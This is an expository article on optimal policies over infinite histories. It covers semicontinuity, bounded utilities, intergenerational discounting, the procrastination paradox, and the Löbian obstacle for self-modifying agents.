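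By upper semicontinuity, for any ε > 0, some prefix of h has no continuation with utility above U(h) + ε. The supremum of the utilities of those continuations is S, so S is at most U(h) + ε. Since this holds for every ε > 0, and U(h) cannot exceed S, U(h) = S and h is a best history. This result is a special case of the theorem that an upper semicontinuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Like Kőnig's lemma, it depends on the alphabet being finite.

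The result extends to an agent in a world with chance. We can list the prefixes after which the agent might have to act. A deterministic policy assigns one of finitely many actions to each prefix, so it too is an infinite sequence over a finite alphabet. Randomising can't help, because the expected utility of a random policy is an average over deterministic ones. It remains to show that, if U is bounded and upper semicontinuous, expected utility is an upper semicontinuous function of the policy.

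For each n, let Uₙ(h) be the supremum of the utilities of all histories that share the first n symbols of h. As n grows, Uₙ(h) falls to U(h), and since U is bounded, the expected value of Uₙ falls to the expected value of U. So if a policy has expected utility v, then for every ε > 0 there is an n for which its expected Uₙ is below v + ε. The expected Uₙ depends only on what the policy does in the first n steps, so any policy that acts the same way during those steps has the same expected Uₙ, and hence an expected utility below v + ε. Expected utility is therefore an upper semicontinuous function of the policy, and the tree argument then gives an optimal policy.

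Wyeth and Hutter derive the existence of optimal policies from compactness and full continuity. They illustrate the need for such a condition with the later-is-better utility, for which no policy is optimal. If a policy first presses at step t with probability pₜ, its expected utility is the sum of pₜ(1 − 1/t) over all t, which is less than 1. A policy that is certain to press for the first time at step N has expected utility 1 − 1/N, which is higher than the first policy's if N is large enough.

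The tree construction fails for this utility. Pressing at the first step gives utility 0, while the utilities of histories that begin with 0 have supremum 1, so the construction chooses 0. It does the same at every later step and produces 0000…, which has utility 0 and is one of the worst histories. Yet every prefix of 0000… can be extended to histories with utilities arbitrarily close to 1.

Upper semicontinuity is sufficient but not necessary for a best policy to exist. The ever-pressed utility is not upper semicontinuous, yet pressing at once is optimal. However, subtracting a continuous function of the history from this utility can leave it with no best policy. For example, subtracting 1/t for a press at step t gives the later-is-better utility, which has no best policy. This cannot happen to an upper semicontinuous utility, because adding or subtracting a continuous function leaves it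 upper semicontinuous.

### The half that approximation from below leaves out

Kosoy, writing as Squark, proposed upper semicontinuity as a requirement on utility functions in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015). The argument starts from the discontinuity of the ever-pressed utility at 0000…. As a single press comes later and later, the histories converge to the one with no press, but their utility stays at 1 and drops to 0 only at the limit. Kosoy calls this a topological pathology of the utility function and argues for admitting only utilities that cannot drop this way at a limit.

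All computable utilities pass this test because they are continuous. Some uncomputable ones also pass, such as "never a disaster" and the finite bonus for living forever. In a 2020 comment, Kosoy took a stricter view, describing discontinuous utility functions in general as strange and poorly motivated. But Kosoy's reason, that an optimal policy may not exist, supports only the weaker requirement from 2015.

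The post's comments include an example of how the requirement helps. A reader asked how an agent could decide whether to devote resources to searching for a fast algorithm without knowing whether the search would ever succeed. Kosoy replied that, with an upper semicontinuous utility, the agent need only consider whether the search succeeds within some finite time T, because a success after T would add too little utility to justify the resources used.

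This makes orthonormal's proposal less attractive. Approximation from below guarantees lower semicontinuity, which ensures that there is a worst policy (by the existence proof applied to −U) but not that there is a best one. Wyeth and Hutter note that a lower-semicomputable function need only be lower semicontinuous, so they assume continuity separately when they need both. If we want programs that approximate utility from below and also want upper semicontinuity to guarantee a best policy, the utility must be continuous, which again excludes the ever-pressed utility.

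Approximation from above guarantees that a best policy exists, but a program may be unable to find it. Suppose an agent must start one of two machines, A or B, and a disaster happens if the machine it starts ever halts. If at least one machine runs forever, some policy achieves the full utility of 1. Take any program meant to choose the right machine, and build A and B so that each runs this program on the pair and halts if and only if the program chooses that machine. (Kleene's recursion theorem allows machines to refer to their own code in this way.) The machine the program chooses then halts, while the other runs forever. So no program makes the best choice in every such case.

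### Settling for a nearly best policy

Perhaps an agent doesn't need a best policy. If utility is bounded above, then for every ε > 0 there is a policy within ε of the supremum. Under the later-is-better utility, pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, and no policy can improve on that by more than 0.01. Demski similarly suggested, in reply to Kosoy, that the agent should aim for a bounded loss, as a logical inductor does, rather than for perfection. Demski called this an intuition and expected it to be harder to achieve for utilities than for beliefs.

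Philosophers have discussed the same kind of choice since at least 1983, when John Pollock described EverBetter Wine, which improves forever. There is no best time to drink it, as there is with an ordinary fine wine that improves for a while and then goes bad, but never drinking it presumably wastes it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes Pollock's passage.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, consider someone whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a life increases with its length but approaches a finite limit, they think the most one can say is "pick a large number", since a large enough number brings the value very close to the limit. If the value is proportional to length, even this advice is unavailable, because the supremum is infinite and no lifespan comes close to it. One can only rank lifespans,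 with two years better than one and three better than two. Settling for nearly the best is therefore possible only if utility is bounded above.

It also requires that the agent carry out its plan. Suppose the agent planned to press at step 100 and reconsiders when it gets there. Pressing now gives 0.99, but pressing at step 200 would give 0.995. Both plans are within 0.01 of the supremum, so the tolerance allows the agent to wait. If it postpones pressing every time, each of its plans is nearly optimal, but it never presses, so it gets 0.

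Someone could even charge the agent for waiting. Moving the press from step t to step t + 1 raises the utility by 1/(t(t + 1)). If each delay costs half of this gain, every delay seems worth paying for, but the payments for endless delays add up to 1/2. The agent never presses and ends up with −1/2, although it could have had 0 by pressing at step 1. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, by Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), identifies a general pattern of this sort, in which a sequence of choices converges to a limit choice whose utility is much lower than the limit of their utilities. The paper finds that agents in such cases can be exploited even though their preferences show no obvious defect.

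A more careful agent would take its own future choices into account. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate this with a man in Purgatory who can repeatedly accept one more day in Hell in exchange for two more days in Heaven afterwards. Each deal seems favourable, so he accepts them all and spends eternity in Hell. His mistake is to evaluate each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

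For the later-is-better utility, however, foresight alone does not produce a plan. Suppose that at every step from the second onward, the agent correctly predicts what it would do later and presses exactly when it would otherwise never press. If it would press at step t, it would not press at any later step. But then at step t + 1 it would predict no later press and so would press, a contradiction. If it would never press at any step, it should press at every step, which is also a contradiction. So no fixed pattern of choices is consistent with the agent's correct predictions.

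Satan's apple, another case from the same paper, shows that foresight can even lead to ruin. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve, who may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden, and she cares more about staying than about any amount of apple. She does better to take each piece, whatever she does about the others, because one piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, but if she takes every piece, she is expelled.

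If Eve decides about all the pieces at once, there is no best choice, and she can settle for some very large finite number. If she decides about one piece at a time, the answer depends on whether she can bind herself to a plan. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece if she can't bind herself and is certain that her present choice has no effect on her later ones. A plan to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because she will have a compelling reason to take the next one.

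The binding also has to be extremely reliable. If Eve has an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each piece after the millionth, she will take infinitely many with probability 1. An agent with the later-is-better utility does not need such reliability. If it plans to press at step 100 but has a small chance of failing, and tries again at each later step, it still gets at least 0.99 with probability 1.

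Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Eve's expulsion does not count against standard decision theory, because she is ruined by her inability to bind herself rather than by an irrational choice. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) suggests rejecting this defence, because excusing every decision rule that leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves has surprising consequences in several other debates in decision theory. The dispute matters less to someone who chooses a policy once and can rely on its being carried out. A nearly best policy is a good answer for that person whenever utility is bounded above, but it is a much weaker answer for an agent that decides afresh at every step.

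Such an agent can fail even when a best policy exists. In a footnote, Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. Always saying "1" is optimal. But no single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent on each occasion, says "0" every time, and loses. They judge Fred irrational if he could have formed an intention at the start that would have made him more likely to succeed, but did not. If he lacked that ability, they judge none of his decisions irrational.

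## What continuity demands: bounded stakes and fading concern for the far future

An agent can settle for a nearly best policy only if its utility function is bounded above. Every continuous utility function on histories over a finite alphabet is bounded both above and below. Continuity also forces events to matter less the later they occur, which many philosophers and economists consider a moral mistake.

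### Why the stakes are bounded

The argument from Kőnig's lemma that gave a single prefix length for each computable utility function also works for any continuous one, if we count a prefix as unfinished while two of its continuations differ in utility by more than 1. So there is a length H such that any two histories with the same prefix of length H have utilities within 1 of each other. There are finitely many prefixes of this length, so the utility function is bounded above and below.

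For example, suppose the utility is t if the first press comes at step t, and 0 if there is no press. This function is unbounded, so it must be discontinuous somewhere, and the discontinuity is again at 0000…. After n zeros, the utility may still be 0, n + 1 or any larger integer. Assigning a different value to 0000… would not make the function continuous, because the utility grows without bound as the first press comes later.

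The proof requires a finite alphabet. If a symbol can be any whole number, utility could equal the value of the first symbol, which a program can compute but which has no upper bound.

### Expected utility under very broad beliefs

Unbounded utilities are a problem for an agent that considers every computable environment possible. De Blanc (2007) models an environment as a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has tested finitely many inputs and is considering another, k. It gives positive probability to every computable function that agrees with the results so far. These probabilities need not be computable, but each function's probability must have a positive lower bound that can be computed from the number of any program for that function. The absolute value of the utility must also be at least as large as some unbounded computable function of the output.

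Under these assumptions, the expected utility of trying k does not exist. The proof has three steps.

1. Let B(n) be the largest output on input k among programs numbered up to n, ignoring those that never halt. For every computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n. If it did so only finitely often, adding a constant to f would give a computable function F that is always greater than B. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program, with some number p, that outputs F(p) on every input. But then B(p) is at least F(p), a contradiction.
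2. Turn program n into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis reproduces the known results on tested inputs. On any other input, it runs program n on k and then searches for a number whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as program n's output.
3. This conversion is mechanical, so a program can calculate a lower bound on the probability of each resulting hypothesis, and hence an upper bound on 1 divided by that probability. By step 1, B exceeds this upper bound infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a utility of absolute value at least 1/p, where p is now the hypothesis's probability. Each contributes at least 1 in absolute value to the expected utility, so the sum cannot converge.

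Suppose a program's probability halves with each extra symbol of its length. A tower of four 2s, 2^(2^(2^2)), is 65,536. A tower of five 2s has 19,729 digits, but the program that prints it is at most a few symbols longer, so its probability is smaller by only a modest factor.

A computable utility function can serve as its own lower bound, so expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

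The 2009 paper extends the argument to policies and infinite sequences of percepts. De Blanc does not require the utility to be computable, only "computably unbounded from above", meaning that for any given number, a program can find a prefix that guarantees a greater utility. The theorem therefore covers some discontinuous utilities over finite alphabets, such as a utility of t for first seeing a press at step t. With that utility, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined as long as the agent has seen no press. If a utility is computably unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

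The environments in this proof play back a fixed sequence of percepts whatever the agent does, so they contribute the same enormous terms to every policy's expected utility. The agent's experience cannot rule them all out, because some of these sequences begin with exactly what the agent has seen so far. Bayes' rule never lowers the probability of an environment that was certain to produce those percepts.

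De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem. The agent could consider fewer environments, or its utility could depend on something other than its percepts, in which case the theorem does not apply. An unbounded but uncomputable utility can also work, such as the length of the shortest program that generates the percepts. If the i-th program has a weight proportional to 1/2ⁱ, this length has a finite expected value under a computable policy, because the i-th program is only about log₂ i symbols long. But hardly anyone would want to maximise it. De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility may be the simplest solution.

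An older argument for bounds does not depend on such broad beliefs. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises it and credits it to the economist Robert Aumann. If utilities have no upper bound, then for any probability of winning, however small, there is a prize good enough to make the gamble better than a long and happy life, even if losing means a poor outcome. The paper accepts this as an argument against unbounded utilities but not against infinite ones. If a long and happy life has infinite utility, no gamble between outcomes of finite utility can be better. A real-valued utility function can't represent this because all its values are finite.

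Bounded utility has the opposite drawback: it makes an agent very cautious once things are going well. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the agent is sure of 0.99, it will refuse any gamble with a 2% chance of 0, whatever the prize, because its expected utility is at most 0.98. Someone who thinks each additional happy life is worth as much as the last will object to this. With a finite alphabet, one step can record only a limited amount of good, so an unbounded total has to build up over time, and the objection to bounds becomes an objection to neglecting the far future.

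### Moving one good ever later

A continuous utility function on infinite histories over a finite alphabet is uniformly continuous, so for any ε > 0 there is a step after which nothing that happens can change the utility by more than ε. This conflicts with treating all times alike.

No continuous utility function over infinite histories can be both impartial and sensitive. Let 1 stand for a good year and 0 for a neutral one. Impartiality requires that swapping the contents of two years never changes a history's utility. Sensitivity requires that if one history has a 1 wherever another does, and in at least one other year, its utility is higher. Suppose a continuous U satisfies both conditions, and let eₜ be the history whose only good year is year t. By impartiality, all the eₜ have the same utility. As t grows, eₜ agrees with 0000… for longer and longer, so by continuity U(eₜ) approaches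 U(0000…). Since U(eₜ) is the same for every t, it must equal U(0000…). But sensitivity requires it to be higher, so no such U exists.

Continuity and impartiality conflict even without sensitivity. For any history g and any n, finitely many swaps turn the history 010101… into one that begins with the first n symbols of g. Impartiality requires all these rearranged histories to have the same utility as 010101…, and continuity requires that utility to equal U(g). So a continuous and impartial utility function gives every history the same value.

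Giving up continuity would not be enough for an impartial person, because no real-valued utility function is both impartial and sensitive, as the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003. The proof is short when every year is either good (1) or neutral (0). List the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the history with a 1 in year n if qₙ < r and a 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same history with its first 0 changed to 1. By sensitivity, U(y(r)) > U(x(r)).

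If s > r, infinitely many rationals lie between r and s, so x(s) has all the good years of x(r) and infinitely many more. If the extra good year in y(r) is not among these additional years, we can swap it with one that is. By impartiality, the swap does not change the utility of y(r), and by sensitivity, x(s) is better than the result. So U(x(s)) > U(y(r)), which means that the intervals between U(x(r)) and U(y(r)), one for each r, do not overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, but there are uncountably many intervals and only countably many rationals, so no such U exists.

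An impartial person could give up numbers as well and only rank the histories. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers 2014) reviews what is then possible. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that there are complete rankings that are impartial and prefer a history in which infinitely many years are better and none worse. His proof relies on the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without describing them. Later work by William Zame and by Lauwers showed that no proof can avoid this, so nobody can explicitly describe such a ranking or program it.

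### What economists mean by "close"

Economists study the same problem using streams, which are infinite sequences of the consumption or welfare of successive generations. Their theorems also assume continuity, but often with a different definition of closeness.

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates about the utility of streams imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. Koopmans's 1972 version, which Lauwers sets out, assumes continuity, counting two streams as close if no generation's consumption differs much between them. It also requires that raising some generations' consumption without lowering any other's never makes a stream worse, that the first generation's consumption matters, and that the ranking of what some generations get does not depend on what the others get. Stationarity requires that the ranking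 of two streams stay the same if both start one period later, with the same consumption placed in front. Together, these postulates imply that utility has the exact form (1 − α)(u(x₁) + αu(x₂) + α²u(x₃) + ⋯), with α between 0 and 1.

Discounting follows even though this notion of closeness does not favour early generations. Stationarity makes the weights change by the same factor α from each generation to the next. If α were 1 and every later generation gained a tiny amount δ, the new stream would be within δ of the old one, but the gains would add up to infinity and outweigh any loss to the first generation. Continuity rules out such a large effect from such a small change. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* also treats the requirement that the first generation matter as an ethical condition, because it stops a planner from starving that generation for small gains that last forever.

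Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, examined impatience under two notions of closeness, the one just described and the product topology, under which streams converge if each generation's welfare does. For streams of 0s and 1s, the second notion is closeness in Cantor space. The paper's best-known theorem, which Diamond credits to Menahem Yaari, uses the first notion and lets welfare take any value from 0 to 1. Under these conditions, no complete ranking of streams is continuous, impartial and sensitive. This also follows from Basu and Mitra's later result, because a complete ranking of these streams that is continuous and sensitive always has a real-valued utility function.

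With a finite alphabet, every utility function is continuous under Diamond's first notion of closeness, including the ever-pressed utility. For example, any two different streams of 0s and 1s differ by 1 in some period, so no stream is close to any other.

Brown and Lewis (1981), in *Myopic Economic Agents*, start instead from impatience and ask which notions of closeness produce it. They call an agent myopic if, whenever it prefers stream x to stream y, it still does so after any fixed improvement to y that begins late enough. For instance, a myopic agent that prefers 3 units a year to 2 would still do so if the second stream rose to 12 units a year from some very distant year onward. The Mackey topology is the most discriminating notion of closeness (of a standard mathematical kind) that makes every continuous preference myopic. The difference between two streams in each period is multiplied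 by a weight, with the weights shrinking to zero over time, and the streams are close if the largest weighted difference is small. A sequence of streams converges only if it does so for every such choice of weights.

In *Future-blindness and the product topology*, Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026) gave a similar characterisation of the product topology. It corresponds to "eventual blindness", a more extreme attitude in which the agent ignores sufficiently late improvements even if their size grows with the delay. If consumption can be arbitrarily large, a discounted sum with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on is myopic but not eventually blind, because an improvement that doubles with each period of delay always adds the same amount to the sum. Over a finite alphabet, improvements cannot keep growing, and the two notions of closeness coincide.

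| Result | When streams count as close | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmans | No single period differs much | With the other postulates, later periods are discounted |
| Diamond | No single period differs much | No complete continuous ranking is impartial and sensitive |
| Basu and Mitra | No notion of closeness needed | No real-valued utility is impartial and sensitive |
| Brown and Lewis | All weighted differences are small, for weights that shrink to zero | Continuous preferences ignore a fixed improvement if it starts late enough |
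| Andrade and colleagues | The streams nearly agree in the first n periods, for some large n | Continuous preferences ignore late improvements even if they grow |

Lauwers (1997), in *Continuity and equity with infinite horizons*, concludes that no notion of closeness is natural for infinite streams and that the content of continuity is therefore "manipulable". The product topology makes it easiest to prove that best choices exist, while Diamond's first notion of closeness is better suited to equity. Svensson (1980, quoted by Andrade and colleagues) similarly wrote that a continuity assumption for such streams "also reflects a value judgement".

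Lauwers's complaint applies to people who defend continuity as a principle of good judgement, because they must explain why they measure closeness between histories in one way rather than another. Computability settles that question, because a computable utility function must be continuous in the topology of Cantor space. Someone who requires continuity for this reason still has to defend computability.

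### A civilisation that ends

The AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor considered that we might want a continuous utility function, but questioned whether there is any time t such that a wonderful civilisation that dies out after t steps would be almost as good as one that lasts forever.

Continuity implies that a civilisation's extinction makes arbitrarily little difference to utility if it happens late enough. Let 1 stand for a year in which the civilisation exists and 0 for a year in which it does not. The histories 1000…, 11000…, 111000… and so on converge to 1111…, so their utilities converge to the utility of lasting forever. Whether we choose a threshold of 1% or a millionth of 1%, there is a year t such that extinction after t lowers utility by less than that percentage of the difference between lasting forever and never existing.

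But continuity does not determine how large t must be. A utility function that counts the first trillion years equally and ignores everything afterwards is continuous. Andrade and colleagues call preferences of this kind N-blind. Many people who answer no to Taylor's question may be thinking of a few thousand years, and continuity does not require them to accept a t that small. Someone who would still answer no for every finite t has to reject continuity, but not necessarily both upper and lower semicontinuity. The finite bonus for living forever, for example, is upper semicontinuous.

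The choice of weights matters a lot in practice. Lauwers reproduces figures by Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber for the future benefit needed to justify giving up one dollar today. At a discount rate of 1.4% a year, the benefit must be about 16 dollars if it comes in 200 years and about 1.1 million dollars if it comes in 1,000 years. At 2.7%, it must be about 206 dollars in 200 years and about 372 billion dollars in 1,000 years. Koopmans's postulates do not favour either rate.

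Lauwers also uses the example of a forest to show what discounting can lead to. If every generation cuts trees at a sustainable rate, each has a welfare of 0.25 forever. Under another plan, the first n generations hold back and have 0.1 each, and the next n cut at full capacity and have 1 each, after which the forest is gone and everyone has 0. With normalised weights and a discount factor α, the second plan is worth 0.1 + 0.9y − y², where y = αⁿ. This is greatest at y = 0.45, where it is 0.3025, more than the sustainable plan's 0.25. For α = 0.99, the best n is about 79, so the forest disappears after some 158 generations. A larger α postpones the destruction but does not prevent it. With α = 0.9999, the forest lasts about 16,000 generations.

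The example is a good objection to adding up discounted welfare, but a weaker one to continuity. If we discount the lowest welfare that any generation has had so far, instead of each generation's own welfare, the utility function is still continuous. The sustainable plan is again worth 0.25, and every plan that destroys the forest is worth less than 0.1. A continuous utility function can therefore rank the sustainable plan above those that destroy the forest, if we drop Koopmans's assumption that each generation's welfare contributes separately.

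### Reasonable judgement or impartiality

Koopmans motivated continuity as a condition of rationality by arguing that a small change in a prospect should not drastically change its value. A continuous utility also guarantees that expected utilities and best policies exist, and it gives an agent no reason to delay forever. But the principle about small changes depends on what counts as small. In Cantor space, the extinction of everyone after year one trillion is a tiny change because an observer could not detect it for a trillion years, but that delay does not make it unimportant.

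Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, held that when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view. Frank Ramsey strongly endorsed this view in 1928 but still used a discount rate in some calculations. Koopmans also admitted an ethical preference for neutrality between generations but thought the mathematics ruled it out. In the 1975 Nobel lecture, which Lauwers quotes, Koopmans described denying distant generations permanently higher consumption as "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin", because providing it would require a substantial sacrifice now.

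Kenneth Arrow made a related argument about a world in which an investment by the first generation benefits every later one. If all generations count equally, the total gain is infinite, so the first generation should give up almost everything. Arrow found this morally unacceptable. Lauwers replies that the argument assumes later generations are at least as well off as earlier ones. If growth is followed by decline, neglecting distant generations may be a much more serious wrong.

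People who keep continuity must accept that some real harms count for almost nothing because of when they occur. They can set the date after which this happens as late as they like, but any choice of date or weights is somewhat arbitrary. If they avoid a fixed date by always looking the same number of years ahead, their plans will change as time passes. A constant discount rate avoids this problem but discounts steeply over long periods.

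Anyone who keeps impartiality has to give up something else, and Basu and Mitra's theorem shows that giving up continuity alone is not enough. One option is to give up sensitivity. The long-run average is impartial, but no finite number of years affects it, so a thousand years of misery at the start would not lower it. The ever-pressed utility is also impartial, but no good after the first adds to it.

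Graciela Chichilnisky's compromise, which Lauwers describes, adds a discounted sum to a term that depends only on the stream's long-run behaviour, so that neither the present nor the distant future alone determines the ranking. An everlasting civilisation can then be much better than any finite one. But the proposal is not impartial, because early years still count for more than later ones. The long-run term is also discontinuous.

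Ramsey's approach, as Koopmans explained in a paper for the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, was to define a neutral utility only on a set of eligible streams, chosen so that all the others are clearly worse. If every year is either good or neutral, the eligible histories can be those with finitely many neutral years, and the utility can be minus the number of those years. On this set, the utility is both impartial and sensitive. All other histories have infinitely many neutral years, so it is natural to give them a utility of minus infinity. This works for a planner who knows that an eligible history is attainable. But an agent that gives positive probability to every computable environment must give positive probability to one in which every year is neutral whatever it does. All its policies then have an expected utility of minus infinity, so it has no basis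 for choosing between them.

The remaining option is to accept an incomplete ranking. For instance, we can rank one stream at least as high as another if, from some generation on, every generation is at least as well off, and the total welfare of the generations before that is at least as high. This rule is explicit, impartial and sensitive. However, it can't compare a stream that gives 0.2 to the first generation and 0.1 to every later odd-numbered one with a stream that gives 0.1 to every even-numbered one, because each is better for infinitely many generations. The overtaking criterion, which compares running totals, prefers the first stream because its total is higher at every date. But it also leaves some pairs unranked, such as two streams whose running totals keep overtaking each other forever.

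## The procrastination paradox

Pressing at once is an optimal policy under the ever-pressed utility. But in the procrastination paradox, agents that care only about whether someone presses can still end up never pressing, because each relies on a later one to do it.

Suppose there is one agent for each step, and each can press the button or wait. Agent n gets utility 1 if it or a later agent presses, and 0 otherwise. Every agent waits if it can prove that a later agent will press, and otherwise it presses. This rule looks safe, because an agent that presses is certain to get 1, and an agent that waits has a proof that it will get 1.

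Agent n can reason as follows.

1. Agent n + 1 follows the rule, so it will either press or have a proof that a later agent will press.
2. Whatever agent n + 1 proves is true.
3. In both cases, some agent after n presses.

Agent n now has a proof that a later agent will press, so it waits. The same reasoning works for every n, so every agent waits and they all get 0. Unlike an agent with the later-is-better utility, none of them prefers a late press to an early one. The mistake must be in step 2, since step 1 follows from the rule and step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2.

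### Sound theories and nonstandard numbers

Step 2 is hard to give up if one wants to build an AI system that improves its own code. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied systems that change their code only after proving that the change is safe. The new version will also act only on proofs, so the old version can approve it if it can prove that whatever the new version proves is true. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky's note on the paradox among the results of a workshop that December. The note includes a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an endless series of agents that trust one another in this way.

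The theorem concerns theories, which are sets of axioms together with everything that follows from them. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves about the whole numbers is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so we can add the axiom "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA" without creating a contradiction. The axiom is false because PA is consistent, so the extended theory is unsound. It proves that some number encodes such a proof, even though, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, it also proves that this number does not.

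A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are the standard model of PA, but PA also has nonstandard models, which contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. ProofWiki's *Existence of Non-Standard Models of Arithmetic* gives a short proof. The proof adds to PA a symbol x and the axioms x ≠ 0, x ≠ 1, x ≠ 2 and so on. Any finite selection of these axioms holds in the ordinary numbers if x is large enough. The compactness theorem states that a set of axioms has a model if every finite part of it has one, so PA with all the new axioms has a model. In that model, counting up from 0 never reaches x.

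Adding axioms can exclude some unwanted numbers but not all. For example, *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* describes a loop of three extra numbers, each the successor of the one before. The axiom that no number equals itself plus 3 rules out this loop. But the compactness argument works for any set of axioms in the same formal language that are true of the ordinary numbers, so some nonstandard numbers always remain possible.

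The button problem also has a nonstandard model. Take the statements "agent 1 waits", "agent 2 waits" and so on for every agent, and add "some agent presses". Any finite set of these statements is true in some history where the press comes late enough. By compactness, all of them are true together in a nonstandard model, where the agent that presses has a nonstandard number. No actual history satisfies them all, because agents 1, 2, 3 and so on all wait only in 0000…, where no agent presses. The ever-pressed utility is discontinuous at 0000… for a similar reason.

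The theorem is about an infinite sequence of theories T₁, T₂, T₃, …, each of which includes PA and proves the next one sound, meaning that for every statement φ, Tₙ proves "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". According to the theorem, all these theories have only nonstandard models, or none if they are inconsistent.

To prove this, let agent n use the theory Tₙ. We can express the agents' rule as a statement of arithmetic if a program can list the axioms of all the theories. By the three steps above, Tₙ proves that some agent after n presses, so agent n waits. This is true for every n, so nobody presses, and Tₙ has proved something false. The standard natural numbers are therefore not a model of Tₙ.

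The theories can still be consistent, as they are in a series that Herreshoff constructed earlier. For each particular agent, these theories prove that it waits, because a finite calculation can check the proof that makes it wait. They also prove that some later agent presses, which causes no contradiction because that agent can have a nonstandard number.

If all the theories are sound, the agents cannot delay forever. After any step n, agent n + 1 either presses the button or has a proof that a later agent will. Because its theory is sound, what it proves is true, so the button is pressed infinitely many times. But by the theorem, these agents cannot all prove that the next agent's theory is sound.

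### Delay or distrust

An agent may never press the button if it trusts its successors too much, but with too little trust it cannot justify even harmless changes to its own code. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows how both problems arise in one simple design.

The agent has a default action. A component called the suggester can propose another action, together with a proof in some theory T that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. The designers therefore need to trust only T, not the suggester.

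Suppose the suggested action replaces the agent's code with a new version of the same design, which checks proofs in a theory T′. The old version has to prove that the new one will do at least as well as the old version's default. The new version departs from its own default only when it has a proof in T′ that the alternative is at least as good, so the old version has to establish that what T′ proves is true.

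A consistent theory T cannot prove that all its own theorems are true, which rules out the natural choice of keeping the same theory, T′ = T. If T could prove this, it would prove that 0 = 1 is not a theorem and hence that T is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem (1955) shows more precisely that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. An agent that trusts its own theory about every statement can therefore prove anything, including false statements about how good its new default policy is.

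In the button problem, the default action is to press, which gives utility 1. If the agent waits, it runs the same code at the next step. If T proves its own soundness, the agent can prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing, so it can wait at every step.

Now let T be ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, with no added axiom about its own soundness. The proof that justified the new version no longer works, and the agent cannot justify even a rewrite that leaves its code unchanged, a difficulty called the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle happens to help in the button problem, because an agent that cannot justify waiting presses the button instead. Fallenstein and Soares warn that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring back the procrastination paradox. *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes the same difficulty and notes that the strongest fixes lead to inconsistency,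 while weaker ones can lead to endless delay.

The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is better than keeping its current code. Such a machine usually cannot prove that the new version's theory is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it also has trouble assessing what would happen if it did not rewrite. If its theory were inconsistent, its current code might accept a faulty proof and by chance adopt the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

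The paradox persists when probabilities replace proofs. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that assigns probabilities to logical statements, partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein found almost the same endless delay in that system.

### Trusting a successor about "never"

One way around the obstacle is to use a weaker theory at each rewrite. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ with added axioms stating that Tₖ is sound. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on for seven rewrites. In the button problem, the agents can put off pressing seven times, but the agent with T₀ has no weaker theory to trust, so it presses. This avoids the paradox, but an agent meant to keep improving itself would eventually run out of theories.

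The series can be endless if the agents trust one another about fewer statements. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) defines Tₙ as PA plus the axiom that if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Assuming ZFC is consistent, no n encodes such a proof, and PA can prove this for each particular n. Each Tₙ therefore proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

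These theories are themselves consistent if ZFC is. The proof begins by supposing the opposite about ZFC.

1. If ZFC is inconsistent, some smallest number n encodes a contradiction in it. The extra axiom of Tₙ then adds nothing to PA. Tₙ₋₁ adds only that PA is consistent, Tₙ₋₂ adds only that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on down to T₀. All these theories are consistent, including T₀.
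2. ZFC can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.
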